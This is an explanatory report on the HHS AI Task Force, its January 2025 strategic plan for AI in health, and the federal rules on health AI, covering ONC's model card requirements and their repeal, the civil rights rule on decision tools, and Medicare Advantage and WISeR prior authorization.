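# The HHS AI Task Force and its strategic plan for AI in health

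## How the task force was created and what it was told to do

The HHS AI Task Force was a group of senior officials at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the federal department for health care, medical research, public health and social services. President Biden called for it in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 ("the 2023 order"), a directive on artificial intelligence that covered the whole federal government. The task force's job was to write a strategic plan for AI in health and human services. HHS released the plan on 10 January 2025, and President Trump revoked the order ten days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*. Individual agencies inside HHS wrote the binding rules on health AI under older statutes, and they finished some of those rules before the task force existed.

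HHS's agencies, which it calls divisions, have different roles in relation to AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether medical products, including devices that run on AI, are safe and effective. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) pays for care through insurance that covers about half of all Americans. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and conducts research. The Indian Health Service directly treats about 2.8 million people at more than 600 hospitals, clinics and health stations. Two smaller offices are also involved. The Office for Civil Rights enforces the laws on discrimination and health privacy, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets standards for electronic health records. The task force produced HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) (the January 2025 Plan), which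 covers all these roles.

No HHS division can alone write a policy for everything involved in a program that warns hospital staff which patients are likely to get worse. FDA has a say if the program counts as a medical device, ONC if it is part of a certified records system, CMS if someone wants Medicare to pay for it, and the Office for Civil Rights if it fails one racial group more than another. The states regulate the practice of medicine, so what the doctor does with the warning is mostly up to them.

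### AI policy at HHS before 2023

HHS had already tried a common policy once. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2021) acknowledged the department's roles as regulator, purchaser and funder, but dealt mainly with getting the department's own staff to use AI more. It proposed an AI Council that would set priorities and report to the Secretary every year, and a "community of practice" in which data scientists and managers from different divisions would share lessons. The Council was to invest in four areas: a workforce fluent in AI, research and innovation, shared tools and data, and ethical use. The four goals of the January 2025 Plan have almost the same headings, but the Plan is more than 190 pages long, compared with seven for the 2021 strategy.

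HHS also created a Chief AI Officer to coordinate the divisions. The January 2025 Plan dates the office and the role to March 2021, but GovWin's *HHS Releases AI Strategy* (2021) reported in January of that year that the department had named Oki Mek to the role.

Mek's office produced HHS's *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook* (2021) that September. It responded to the earlier Executive Order 13960, which had set nine principles for the government's own use of AI and required each department to publish a yearly list of its AI uses (the use case inventory). The playbook condensed the nine principles into six, which were that AI should be fair, transparent, accountable, secure, respectful of privacy, and reliable. It also gave managers questions to ask at each stage of a project. One example is a model that uses past health spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tend to spend less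 than white patients with the same need, so such a model can steer care away from them. The advice was practical, but the playbook states that it is not "a formal policy or standard". Its main readers were the leaders of HHS divisions and their project managers, and hospitals, insurers and software makers had little reason to read it.

### The health tasks in the 2023 order

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered AI across the health sector. Most of its health tasks are in section 8(b), and one more, on public benefits, is in section 7.2(b). Nearly all the deadlines run from the date of the order, but the 365 days for the strategic plan began only when the task force was created.

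| Task | Provision | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the task force | 8(b)(i) | 90 days | 28 January 2024 |
| Publish a plan on automated systems in public benefits | 7.2(b)(i) | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
| Direct divisions to develop a strategy on the quality of health AI | 8(b)(ii) | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
| Consider action on nondiscrimination law | 8(b)(iii) | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
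| Establish an AI safety program | 8(b)(iv) | 365 days | 29 October 2024 |
| Develop a strategy for regulating AI in drug development | 8(b)(v) | 365 days | 29 October 2024 |
| Write the strategic plan | 8(b)(i) | 365 days from the task force's creation | 27 January 2025 |

The strategic plan had to contain policies and frameworks for the responsible use of AI, "possibly including regulatory action, as appropriate", and to identify guidance and resources in seven areas:

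- (A) predictive and generative AI in the delivery and financing of care, with attention to human oversight of what the software produces;
- (B) long-term monitoring of safety and real-world performance, including performance across population groups, and a way to tell regulators, developers and users about product updates;
- (C) equity, through representative data for new models and checks for bias in existing ones;
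- (D) safety, privacy and security standards built into software development, including defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks;
- (E) documentation that helps users judge where a tool is safe and appropriate locally;
- (F) work with state, local, tribal and territorial agencies on good uses of AI;
- (G) uses of AI that make work in the sector more efficient and satisfying, for instance by cutting paperwork.

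The quality strategy was narrower and more technical. It required HHS to determine how to check whether AI tools in the sector remain of adequate quality. The strategy had to include an "AI assurance policy" for evaluating the tools' performance and a description of the infrastructure needed to assess algorithms before sale and check them afterwards against real-world data.

The wording on discrimination was weak. The Secretary had to "consider appropriate actions" to help care providers that receive federal money understand and obey the nondiscrimination laws, but could have met the deadline without taking any. The examples given were technical assistance and guidance in response to complaints.

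HHS was to work on the safety program with Patient Safety Organizations, federally listed bodies that receive voluntary, legally confidential error reports from health care providers. The partners would first agree on a common way to recognise clinical errors that result from AI, and specify a central repository for incidents that harmed patients, caregivers or others, including through bias and discrimination. They would then analyse the reports, which remained voluntary, and circulate informal recommendations.

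The drug-development strategy had to set out principles for regulating AI at each phase of development. It also had to identify where HHS would need new rules, guidance or "additional statutory authority", what money and staff the department already had, and which risks identified in the order's general AI safety work applied to drug development.

The public-benefits plan covered the software that states and localities use to run benefits such as Medicaid. It addressed notice to applicants that an automated system is in use, regular checks for unjust denials, discretion for expert staff, and appeal to a human reviewer. HHS (2024) released it on 29 April, the first working day after the deadline.

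These are all instructions to the department. None of them puts a duty on a hospital, an insurer or a software company, and an executive order cannot give a department powers that Congress has withheld. The order assigns only the strategic plan to the task force by name and leaves the rest to the Secretary, though in practice the same few officials worked on both. News coverage sometimes missed this distinction. Healio's *Executive order directs HHS to monitor AI safety in health care* (2023), for example, reported that the task force itself would set up the safety program.

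### December 2023: testimony and voluntary commitments

One of those officials was Micky Tripathi, the National Coordinator and head of ONC. Secretary Xavier Becerra had asked him to help coordinate the department's AI work. In testimony to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 13 December 2023, six weeks after the order, Tripathi described the department's aim as the "fair, appropriate, valid, effective, and safe" use of AI (*Statement of Micky Tripathi*, 2023).

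At the hearing, HHS told the committee that it was reviewing how AI fits existing regulation and "exploring areas where additional statutory authority may be necessary", but it did not ask for any specific power. Most of the testimony described work already under way. FDA had authorised more than 690 AI-enabled devices, and NIH had put at least $200 million into AI research in the 2023 fiscal year. From 1 January 2024, CMS would require private Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, so they could not rely on an algorithm that ignored those circumstances.

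Tripathi also explained that a well-built model's predictions can get worse even if no one changes the software, because a hospital's patients may differ from those in the training data or its staff may change how they record information over time. Certified health IT, such as electronic records, is in use at 97% of hospitals, so a flawed model distributed through it can affect many patients.

HHS listed five priorities for the period ahead: policies for safe adoption, quality assurance, grants and contracts, public education, and AI for its own operations. Within twelve to eighteen months it intended to have "a comprehensive approach to quality assurance", and it would evaluate the need for an assurance lab project to test and validate algorithms. HHS used tentative wording throughout ("seeks to explore", "aspires to"), which is reasonable for a department that had not yet formed its task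 force.

The next day, the White House announced a more concrete step from the private sector, with 28 health care providers and payers signing voluntary commitments on their use of AI. They included CVS Health, Mass General Brigham, Geisinger, Duke Health and the insurers Oscar and Premera Blue Cross. Fifteen AI developers had already made promises to the White House, so HHS described the new group as the "demand side", meaning organisations that buy or build AI for their own use in care, according to BenefitsPRO's *28 health care providers commit to Biden's AI safety pledge* (2023).

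White House officials Brainard, Tanden and Prabhakar (2023) report in *Delivering on the Promise of AI to Improve Health Outcomes* that the signatories promised to tell users whenever content was largely AI-generated and no person had reviewed or edited it. For applications that run on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots), the signatories promised to follow a risk management framework, monitor for harm and address any they found. They also pledged to develop uses of AI that widen access, lower costs or reduce clinician burnout. The officials mention no audit, deadline or penalty, so the commitments relied on the signatories' good faith.

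The commitments were meant to align the industry around five principles known as FAVES, the same five Tripathi had used before Congress. HHS later defined them in the January 2025 Plan. A model is fair if its outcomes show no prejudice or favouritism toward people because of their inherent or acquired characteristics. It is appropriate if its outputs suit the particular setting and population. It is valid if it accurately estimates what it is supposed to, on both the developer's data and outside data. It is effective if it has shown a benefit in real-world conditions, and safe if it carries no known unacceptable risk and its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks.

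The gap between valid and effective is the easiest to overlook. A model may correctly predict a dangerous infection and still help nobody, because the alert arrives after the nurse has noticed or because staff have learned to ignore alerts. Even if tests on stored records show that a model is valid, it has to be tested on the ward to show that it is effective.

### The task force at work

HHS formed the task force on time or very nearly so. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (29 January 2024) lists it among the completed 90-day actions but does not give the date it was created. The fact sheet also credits the task force with coordinating guiding principles on racial bias in health care algorithms, its first piece of work.

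Because the task force started in late January 2024, its strategic plan was due in late January 2025, possibly a week after the next presidential inauguration. Nobody knew in early 2024 who the next president would be, but the schedule left no spare time to carry out the plan under the administration that had ordered it.

Greg Singleton, then Chief AI Officer, described how the task force worked at a health technology conference in Orlando in March 2024, Healthcare Dive reported. Its members were mostly the heads of divisions: CMS, FDA, ONC, NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They met monthly. Eight working groups under them raised questions and brought them suggestions for a decision. Five of the groups covered parts of the health sector: research and discovery, drugs and devices, health care and human services, public health, and critical infrastructure. The other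 three covered biosecurity, ethics and responsibility, and the department's internal operations.

Tripathi co-chaired the task force with Syed Mohiuddin, counselor to the deputy secretary. Healthcare Dive's *As fast as possible but no faster than is safe* quotes Mohiuddin on the task force's "significant progress" that spring. The pairing made sense because Tripathi ran an office with regulatory experience in health software, and Mohiuddin worked for the department's second-in-command, whom division heads would have to listen to.

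Singleton started with powers the divisions already had. CMS could look at its authority over benefits and payment, and the Office for Civil Rights at the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. ONC had just finished a rule on disclosing how algorithms in certified records systems work, and FDA had its review process for devices. Singleton said these existing tools did not give "the answer for what AI should be in 10 years," and doubted they would be enough for systems that keep learning in use, which need some "assurance, monitoring, risk-management practices" around them.

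The task force spent its first months on the April deadlines. Tripathi, in remarks reported by BenefitsPRO, listed four items: the public-benefits plan, the strategy for assessing the quality of AI tools, possible action on nondiscrimination, and an NIH task on screening synthetic nucleic acids, the made-to-order DNA and RNA that a bad actor could misuse. The NIH task came from the order's biosecurity provisions and explains why a health task force needed a biosecurity group.

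The task force also wanted outside views. On 11 April, ONC's advisory committee spent most of a day hearing from experts at hospitals, universities, insurers and federal agencies. In ONC's *Health Information Technology Advisory Committee Meeting Transcript* (2024), Tripathi tells the committee that the hearing will inform both the task force and ONC's rules.

A second body, the AI Governance Board, oversaw the department's own use of AI. HHS created it in response to Memorandum M-24-10, which the White House budget office issued in March 2024 to set requirements for AI inside government. According to HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), the deputy secretary chaired the board, which first met in May. By 1 December 2024, divisions had to apply minimum safeguards to any AI that could affect people's safety or rights, or stop using it until they did, unless they obtained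 an extension or a waiver. The task force could not impose comparable requirements on private hospitals.

### The July 2024 reorganisation

By the summer, Tripathi was acting Chief AI Officer as well as head of ONC and co-chair of the task force. An HHS spokesperson quoted by MeriTalk explained the choice by pointing to his expertise and relationships across the department. Becerra formalized the arrangement on 25 July 2024. ONC became the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy/ONC (ASTP/ONC), headed by Tripathi and responsible for technology, data and AI policy across HHS.

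Until then, ONC, the Assistant Secretary for Administration, and the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which deals with emergencies, had shared that responsibility (Nextgov, *HHS reorg seeks to streamline tech, cyber policy*, 2024). The reorganization brought together the Chief AI Officer, the Chief Data Officer and a revived post of Chief Technology Officer. Tripathi's reason was that ONC had long played "an informal role" in department-wide policy and the change "formalizes this function" (Wicklund, *HHS Reorganizes ONC to Highlight AI, Cybersecurity Governance*, 2024). The Chief AI Officer would set AI policy for HHS, manage the risks of its internal uses, coordinate its approach to the health sector, and oversee training and recruitment.

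The change left out the Chief Information Officer, who is responsible for the department's computer systems and kept reporting to a different assistant secretary. The people who wrote AI policy and the people who ran the computer systems therefore had separate bosses. Becerra had made the change by amending the department's statement of organisation in a notice in the Federal Register (2024), and a later Secretary could undo it just as easily. HHS (2026) did so on 31 March 2026, when it moved the Chief AI Officer back under the Chief Information Officer "to better integrate policy and operations".

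In October 2024 Tripathi was still acting Chief AI Officer while HHS looked for a permanent one. At a Washington conference that month, Tripathi described work on each of the strategic plan's main domains, "externally focused as well as internal". Tripathi also warned that people with poor or no insurance get less care, that this shows in the records health AI learns from, and that "machines are unfortunately going to pick that up". The plan was expected in January 2025, according to Government Executive's *HHS looks to balance use of clinical data in AI*.

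## What the January 2025 strategic plan says

HHS released the January 2025 Plan on 10 January, 17 days before the 2023 order's deadline. HHS calls the full version "deliberately expansive", and it also published a separate, shorter overview.

The Plan has four goals: to get more health AI developed and adopted, to make it trustworthy, to widen access to it, and to train the people who will use it. HHS applies them to five primary domains, which are medical research, medical products, healthcare delivery, human services (social programs such as cash assistance, child care and support for older people) and public health. Two more chapters, on cybersecurity and the department's own operations, support these five domains.

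The plan's detail is in its action plans, which in the primary domains usually list HHS's "actions to date" under each goal, followed by near-term and long-term priorities. The actions to date are mostly programs and rules that HHS divisions started under their own authority, some of them years before the task force existed. The priorities are new, but they have no dates, and most don't name a division. Their wording is also cautious. Of the eleven near-term priorities on biosecurity, data security and privacy in medical research, six begin with "explore" and one with "consider".

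### The disclaimer

In a disclaimer near the front of the Plan, HHS states that the Plan does not modify or interpret any requirement under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (the main statute behind FDA's powers), the Public Health Service Act, FDA's regulations or other law. The Plan creates no rights or obligations for any member of the public, and it is not an FDA guidance document. Guidance does not bind companies either, but it describes how FDA currently interprets the law, and a device maker could not rely on the Plan for such a description.

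HHS could use the Plan to tell its divisions what to work on and to warn the industry where rules might come. The Plan lists the department's tools as regulation, guidance, grants, public education and its own purchasing, and HHS intended to seek new legal powers "where appropriate". The Chief AI Officer was to lead the work. But for anything to change for a hospital or an insurer, a division would first have to write a rule, publish guidance or award a grant under its existing powers.

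### Research and medical products

NIH's large medical research programs already included Bridge2AI, which pays for biomedical datasets that are ready for AI to use, and STRIDES, which gives researchers discounted cloud computing. HHS credits STRIDES with about $120 million in savings. ARPA-H, the HHS agency for high-risk research, was funding work on computer models that might one day supply the safety evidence for a drug's first trial in people.

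The clearest new proposals are guidelines telling federally funded researchers when they may use AI in place of animal studies and how they may use it to draft grant applications. HHS would also use AI to speed up grant review. In the longer term, it would work with industry to develop a "research model card", a standard summary of a model's purpose, inputs, outputs, outside validation and maintenance. NIH is the obvious division to do most of this, though HHS does not assign the work.

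The main difficulty with medical products is that FDA has traditionally judged a device as it stands when it goes on the market, while an AI device may change afterwards. FDA had already issued guidance on how manufacturers can describe planned changes in advance. In October 2024 it also announced a virtual laboratory with the Department of Veterans Affairs, where federal agencies and companies could test health AI.

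By May 2024, CMS had established payment for at least eight AI-enabled devices, which HHS puts at less than 5% of those FDA had authorised. Companies have little reason to develop new devices if hospitals cannot get paid for using them. HHS therefore proposed to bring CMS, NIH, FDA and ONC together to agree on standard payment pathways, and to expand a program that gives developers early feedback from insurers.

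Some software falls outside FDA's authority because the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds from the legal definition of a device. A program that predicts which patients will miss appointments, or an insurer's algorithm for reviewing requests for treatment, may go into use without any regulatory review, validation or testing. HHS's near-term priority was to "assess mechanisms" for overseeing such software, and it did not choose one.

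### Healthcare delivery and the example of prior authorization

The healthcare delivery chapter has some of the boldest proposals in the Plan. HHS raises the possibility of regulations requiring hospitals and insurers to set up internal committees to review all their uses of AI. It would also explore ways to encourage audits by certified bodies with no conflict of interest. It would set up regional centres to give poorer clinics technical help. The work already under way was more modest. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the division that oversees Patient Safety Organizations, had started the AI safety program that the 2023 order required, and HHS hoped eventually to use an existing national database as the central repository for incidents.

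HHS lists prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment, among the promising uses of AI because software can quickly check the medical information and approve simple requests. It warns that a tool may produce a decision that does not fit the terms of the coverage, the patient's circumstances or the law. HHS also mentions lawsuits and concern in Congress over insurers' use of algorithms to deny requests.

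Suppose an 80-year-old woman with private Medicare Advantage insurance breaks her hip. Software uses the records of similar patients to predict that she will need 14 days in a nursing facility. She also has dementia and lives alone. If the insurer refuses to pay for day 15 because of the prediction, it has treated her as an average patient.

The CMS rule in force since January 2024 already forbade this, though insurers could use an algorithm to assist with a decision. In December 2024 CMS proposed further guardrails. HHS therefore focused on enforcement. It planned to increase oversight under existing laws, including those against denying covered, medically necessary services, and to write guidelines on how to comply with them when using AI.

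HHS does not name an enforcer, but in this case it would have to be CMS. Its staff would need to get the insurer's files and find out whether anyone considered the woman's dementia before payment stopped. FDA and ONC would usually have no role, because an insurer's own algorithm is seldom a medical device or part of certified health IT. The insurer's medical reviewers would have to do the daily checking. The Plan gives no number of audits, no budget and no date, so readers cannot tell from it how much better protected she would be.

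Better enforcement would not solve another problem that HHS describes. Hospitals are buying AI to increase what they collect, and insurers are buying it to check and refuse claims. Both can end up spending more on administration, and hospitals may bill patients for what insurers refuse to pay.

### Human services and the April 2024 plan on public benefits

HHS has less control over human services because states, localities, tribes and community organisations deliver most of the programs. It says its authority over their use of AI is limited, and acknowledges that it lacks a robust approach to oversight, including certification and outside evaluation.

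Its main contribution was the April 2024 public-benefits plan. In that document, as HHS later summarised it, the department advised state, local, tribal and territorial governments to:

- keep an inventory of their automated systems and set up a formal process for evaluating the risks;
- estimate the benefits and risks of a system, and measure the quality of the data behind it;
- consult the workers who will use a system, and train them;
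- preserve human judgment, and allow people to opt out.

The 2023 order called for notice to applicants and appeals to a human reviewer. HHS's summary does not mention either by name, though it does refer to protecting recipients' interests and civil liberties. The advice on human review was still incomplete in January 2025, when one of HHS's near-term priorities was to clarify the role of human intervention in automated systems.

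Notice and appeals help most when an agency formally denies a benefit, and less when someone never applies. HHS gives the example of a chatbot that wrongly leads people to believe they are ineligible. If those people don't apply, they have no denial to appeal, and the agency might never learn of the mistake.

The Department of Agriculture published a similar framework the same month, which helped because the same state offices often run HHS's cash assistance and Agriculture's food benefits. Both documents are advisory, but HHS also proposed adding AI safety and transparency requirements to the conditions of block grants and federal contracts. Those requirements could have force because a state that takes the money accepts the conditions, but HHS listed the proposal among its long-term priorities.

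Two smaller divisions, the Administration for Children and Families and the Administration for Community Living, were already funding organisations that use AI, for example in chatbots and in robots for assisted living. The Administration for Children and Families had also issued a policy that requires its staff and contractors to check the output of generative AI and be open about using it.

### Public health, cybersecurity and internal operations

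In public health, the Plan assigns CDC to research how well AI works in disease prevention and to put it to use. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response would coordinate the use of AI in emergencies. HHS sees the condition of public health data as the main obstacle. The COVID-19 pandemic showed how hard it was to collect, share and analyse information quickly. Software that detects outbreaks needs reports from many places, so it can miss an outbreak that starts in a county whose health department cannot send usable data. Federal work to modernise public health data systems had been going on for nearly a decade, but most of it was not designed with AI in mind.

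The cybersecurity chapter is nine pages long, compared with 34 for healthcare delivery. It covers the security of the systems that health and human services depend on, but HHS put some of its security proposals in other chapters. In the research chapter, for example, HHS proposes to explore ways to protect models and health data from deliberate attacks, and to consider funding an evaluation of encryption methods that let researchers combine data without seeing how the records link.

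HHS could act on its internal operations without persuading anyone outside the department. Its 2023 inventory listed 164 uses of AI. FDA, for instance, was exploring one AI tool to remove duplicate reports of harmful drug reactions and another to search social media for new names for opioids.

### How the Plan measures up to the 2023 order

For each of the order's seven areas, the table sets out examples of what HHS had already done and what it proposed.

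| Area in the order | Already under way | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| (A) AI in care and its financing, with human oversight | CMS's advice to Medicare Advantage insurers on algorithms | Guidelines on the role of clinicians, depending on a tool's risk |
| (B) Long-term monitoring | AHRQ's safety program; ARPA-H research on detecting and correcting models that no longer fit their patients | Recommended minimum standards for evaluating a tool's risk, possibly including how often to monitor it |
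| (C) Equity | Civil rights rule on decision support; NIH's AIM-AHEAD program for under-represented communities | Sharing of research on how to make training data representative |
| (D) Safety, privacy and security | Existing health privacy and security rules | Guidelines on re-identification and on when patients must authorise the use of their data |
| (E) Documentation for users | ONC's transparency rule for certified health IT | Model cards for AI outside FDA's authority |
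| (F) Work with states, localities and tribes | The April 2024 public-benefits plan | A fuller guide to buying AI tools |
| (G) Efficiency and satisfaction at work | Grants for AI in human services | Guidelines on adopting AI while keeping human contact |

HHS addressed all seven areas, but unevenly. Documentation is among the strongest, because ONC's requirements had applied since 1 January 2025. Workplace satisfaction is weaker. Under the heading of using AI to ease the shortage of human services staff, HHS lists only a Department of Labor publication from October 2024 and no action of its own. For monitoring, the order also called for a way to tell regulators, developers and users about product updates. FDA's guidance on planned changes comes close to providing this, but it applies only to devices.

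This was probably enough to comply with the order, which left regulatory action optional. HHS could satisfy much of the rest by describing what it had and what it planned to do.

### Reception and criticism

The first notices from trade and professional groups were short and mostly neutral. The American Hospital Association (2025) told its members that the Plan would have "no immediate regulatory impact". *HHS Releases AI Strategic Plan* (Animashaun, 2025), written for hospitals that serve many low-income patients, described it as a roadmap that emphasises safety, equity and access. AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025), a newsletter for health informatics specialists, and ADvancing States' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategic Plan* (2025), written for state agencies that serve older and disabled people, described it in much the same terms.

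Notices like these are meant to tell members what a document contains, so their tone is weak evidence of what the groups thought of the plan. DLA Piper's *HHS releases AI Strategic Plan* (2025), written for businesses, also called the plan a roadmap, but opened by noting that it came ten days before a change in administration.

That timing is the most obvious weakness, because the political appointees who had led the work were about to leave and their successors did not have to adopt their priorities. In HHS's defence, the order had set the timetable, and publishing late would have been worse. Some of the work listed in the Plan also had its own legal basis. For example, the civil rights requirements on decision support were to take effect on 1 May 2025 under a rule HHS had already finalised. The priorities had no such basis, and in December 2025 HHS released a different strategy, which the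 law firm Epstein Becker & Green describes as part of an effort to promote the use of AI inside the department.

Funding is a more serious problem than the Plan's confident tone suggests. HHS concedes that its support for clinics and hospitals adopting AI "would likely require additional funding", and the phrase "explore resourcing" recurs throughout the action plans. HHS can fairly reply that guidelines cost little and that it had already run similar programs to help providers adopt electronic records. That reply is adequate for the proposals on privacy or liability, but less so for the goal of widening access, because a community health centre without technical staff cannot do much with a guideline.

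The Plan is also very broad. HHS had little choice, since the order covered everything from drug research to welfare offices, and the Plan's length makes it a useful catalogue of programs and rules that already applied to health AI. But HHS did not rank its priorities beyond dividing them into near-term and long-term, so a division head who could fund only three projects could not tell from the Plan which three to choose.

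The Plan is not binding on hospitals or insurers because HHS could not have imposed new duties on them through a strategic plan. It would first have had to propose rules under a particular statute and take public comments, and the Plan identifies places where it might do so. That limit does not explain why HHS set so few firm tasks for itself, since it needed no new law to give its own divisions deadlines. The White House had set deadlines for HHS in the 2023 order.

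## The rules, safety reporting and outside testing behind the policy

The January 2025 Plan could not bind hospitals or insurers, but four parts of HHS already had rules or guidance for them or their suppliers. These are all based on statutes older than the 2023 order, so they did not lapse when President Trump revoked that order. To repeal a rule, HHS normally has to propose the change and take public comments, and ONC has now done this with its main AI requirements.

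| Instrument | Legal basis | Who does what | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1, ONC's disclosure rule | Federal health IT certification program | Developers of certified records describe their predictive tools and manage the risks | These duties end on 28 December 2026 |
| Civil rights rule on decision tools | Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Hospitals, clinicians and insurers look for discrimination and reduce it | In force |
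| Medicare Advantage coverage rule | Medicare statute | Insurers judge each patient's own circumstances | In force |
| WISeR | CMS's power to test payment models | Contractors use AI to help review requests for treatment | Running in six states |
| FDA's AI guidance | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | FDA recommends what companies should submit | Not binding; loosened in part in January 2026 |

### ONC's disclosure rule and its repeal

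ONC published the HTI-1 rule ("Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability") in January 2024, partly to carry out the 21st Century Cures Act (ONC, 2024). The rule sets conditions for certifying electronic records software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, so developers that want to sell to hospitals practically need it.

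The AI requirements apply to "predictive" decision support. The Congressional Research Service quotes ONC's definition, which covers technology that derives relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. An example is a program trained on old records to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. ONC requires less information about a reminder programmed from a published guideline, which falls outside the definition.

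For predictive tools there are 31 items, often called a "model card". ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists them, and they include:

- who developed the tool and who paid for the work;
- whether the tool should inform, augment or replace a clinician's decision;
- which patients it is for, and where users should not rely on it;
- which patients the developer left out of the training data, and whether the tool uses race, sex or date of birth as an input;
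- how well it performed on data from another source, and who ran that test;
- how often the developer checks and updates it.

Developers also have to analyse and reduce each tool's risks under eight headings, which range from validity and fairness to security and privacy.

HTI-1 sets no minimum standard of accuracy. Developers may mark several of the most useful items as unavailable, including outside validation, performance on the hospital's own data, and studies of whether patients did better. A hospital could therefore learn only from a sepsis tool's card that nobody had tested it elsewhere, which is useful to know before buying but doesn't show that the tool works.

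The rule also has a large gap. Developers of certified records do not have to fill in the items for tools that a hospital builds itself or buys from another company (ONC, 2024), even if that company's predictions appear inside the certified record.

In December 2025 HHS proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, and took comments until 27 February 2026. ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements.

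ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It was less drastic than the overhaul ONC had first proposed, according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, counts 14 criteria removed and seven revised. But ONC kept the full repeal of the AI requirements. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, developers no longer have to display the items for predictive tools, keep them up to date or follow the risk management requirements. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, and the HTI-1 requirements apply until then.

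Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The law firm Reed Smith had found another reason in the proposal, to bring ONC into line with the White House's deregulatory approach to AI.

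The first reason for the repeal is probably true, since a doctor on a night shift has no time to read about training data. But it is a weak reason, because the people who need the card are the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety, as some commenters told ONC. A large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal. The cost argument is hard to assess because HHS's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings, or about $108 million a year, covers all of HTI-5, not only the AI part. FDA does not review many of the tools built into health records, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the main federal safeguard on those tools.

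Hospitals can still write the 31 items into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system will probably get most of what it asks for. A small rural hospital has less leverage over a records company, and may have no one on staff who could judge the answers.

### The civil rights rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive money from HHS. In May 2024 the Office for Civil Rights issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Unlike HTI-1, which regulates the companies that supply these tools, the rule regulates the organisations that use them. DLA Piper (2024) points out that the rule counts Medicare payments as federal assistance for the first time, so any provider who accepts them must comply.

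The rule also covers tools that don't use AI, such as a paper flowchart that helps staff decide whom to treat first. AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, notes that the definition includes tools for prior authorization and for judging medical necessity, so insurers have duties under the rule too.

The general ban took effect on 5 July 2024. Since 1 May 2025, organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of the six characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The Office for Civil Rights explained these duties in a letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), on the day HHS released the January 2025 Plan. The letter gives the example of an equation that estimates kidney function. An older version gives a different result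 if the clinician selects "Black", and its use has led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. A hospital can solve the problem by switching to a newer version that leaves race out.

As worded, the rule's duty to look for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs. The spending-based model in HHS's 2021 playbook, for example, could disadvantage Black patients without using any information about race. A hospital that used it could still violate the general ban, but the duty to look for risky tools would not clearly cover the model.

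What counts as reasonable depends on the organisation. The HHS Office for Civil Rights expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice, and it may consider whether the developer supplied information about the tool's inputs. HTI-1 required developers of certified records to provide this information. Once HTI-5 takes effect, hospitals will have to ask for it, and a hospital that receives none may find it easier to argue that it did all it reasonably could.

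The provision was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) in February 2026. ONC also cited the nondiscrimination rule in October as a reason for dropping the model cards, which suggests that HHS still considers the rule in effect. The rule does not require hospitals to report which tools they use, and the Office for Civil Rights lists telling patients about them only as an optional step, so the office depends heavily on complaints to enforce it. A patient who does not know that software affected her care is unlikely to complain.

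### Medicare Advantage and the WISeR experiment

CMS regulated insurers' coverage decisions and largely did not regulate the software. Its April 2023 rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers to follow the coverage criteria of original Medicare, the program the government runs itself. Insurers may add their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and they must publish them along with the evidence. A physician or another suitable health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it.

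In February 2024 CMS answered insurers' questions about how this applied to algorithms. It confirmed that a prediction like the one for the woman with the broken hip cannot by itself justify ending payment, and it warned that software must not apply unpublished criteria or change the criteria over time. A model that kept learning and slowly became stricter would change the insurer's coverage policy without any announcement.

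In December 2024, CMS proposed extra guardrails that would have required insurers to provide equitable access to services whether or not they used AI. CMS left these out when it finalised other parts of the proposal in April 2025, but the 2023 rule stayed in place.

CMS then used the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model to introduce AI-assisted prior authorization into original Medicare, where doctors had seldom needed permission in advance. It announced the model on 27 June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and started it on 1 January 2026. WISeR covers over a dozen procedures in six states: Texas, Oklahoma, Arizona, Ohio, New Jersey and Washington.

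Six private technology companies review the requests. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies can earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. This resembles the incentive in Medicare Advantage, where a private insurer keeps what it does not spend on care. CMS added two safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, though this second safeguard helps only patients who appeal.

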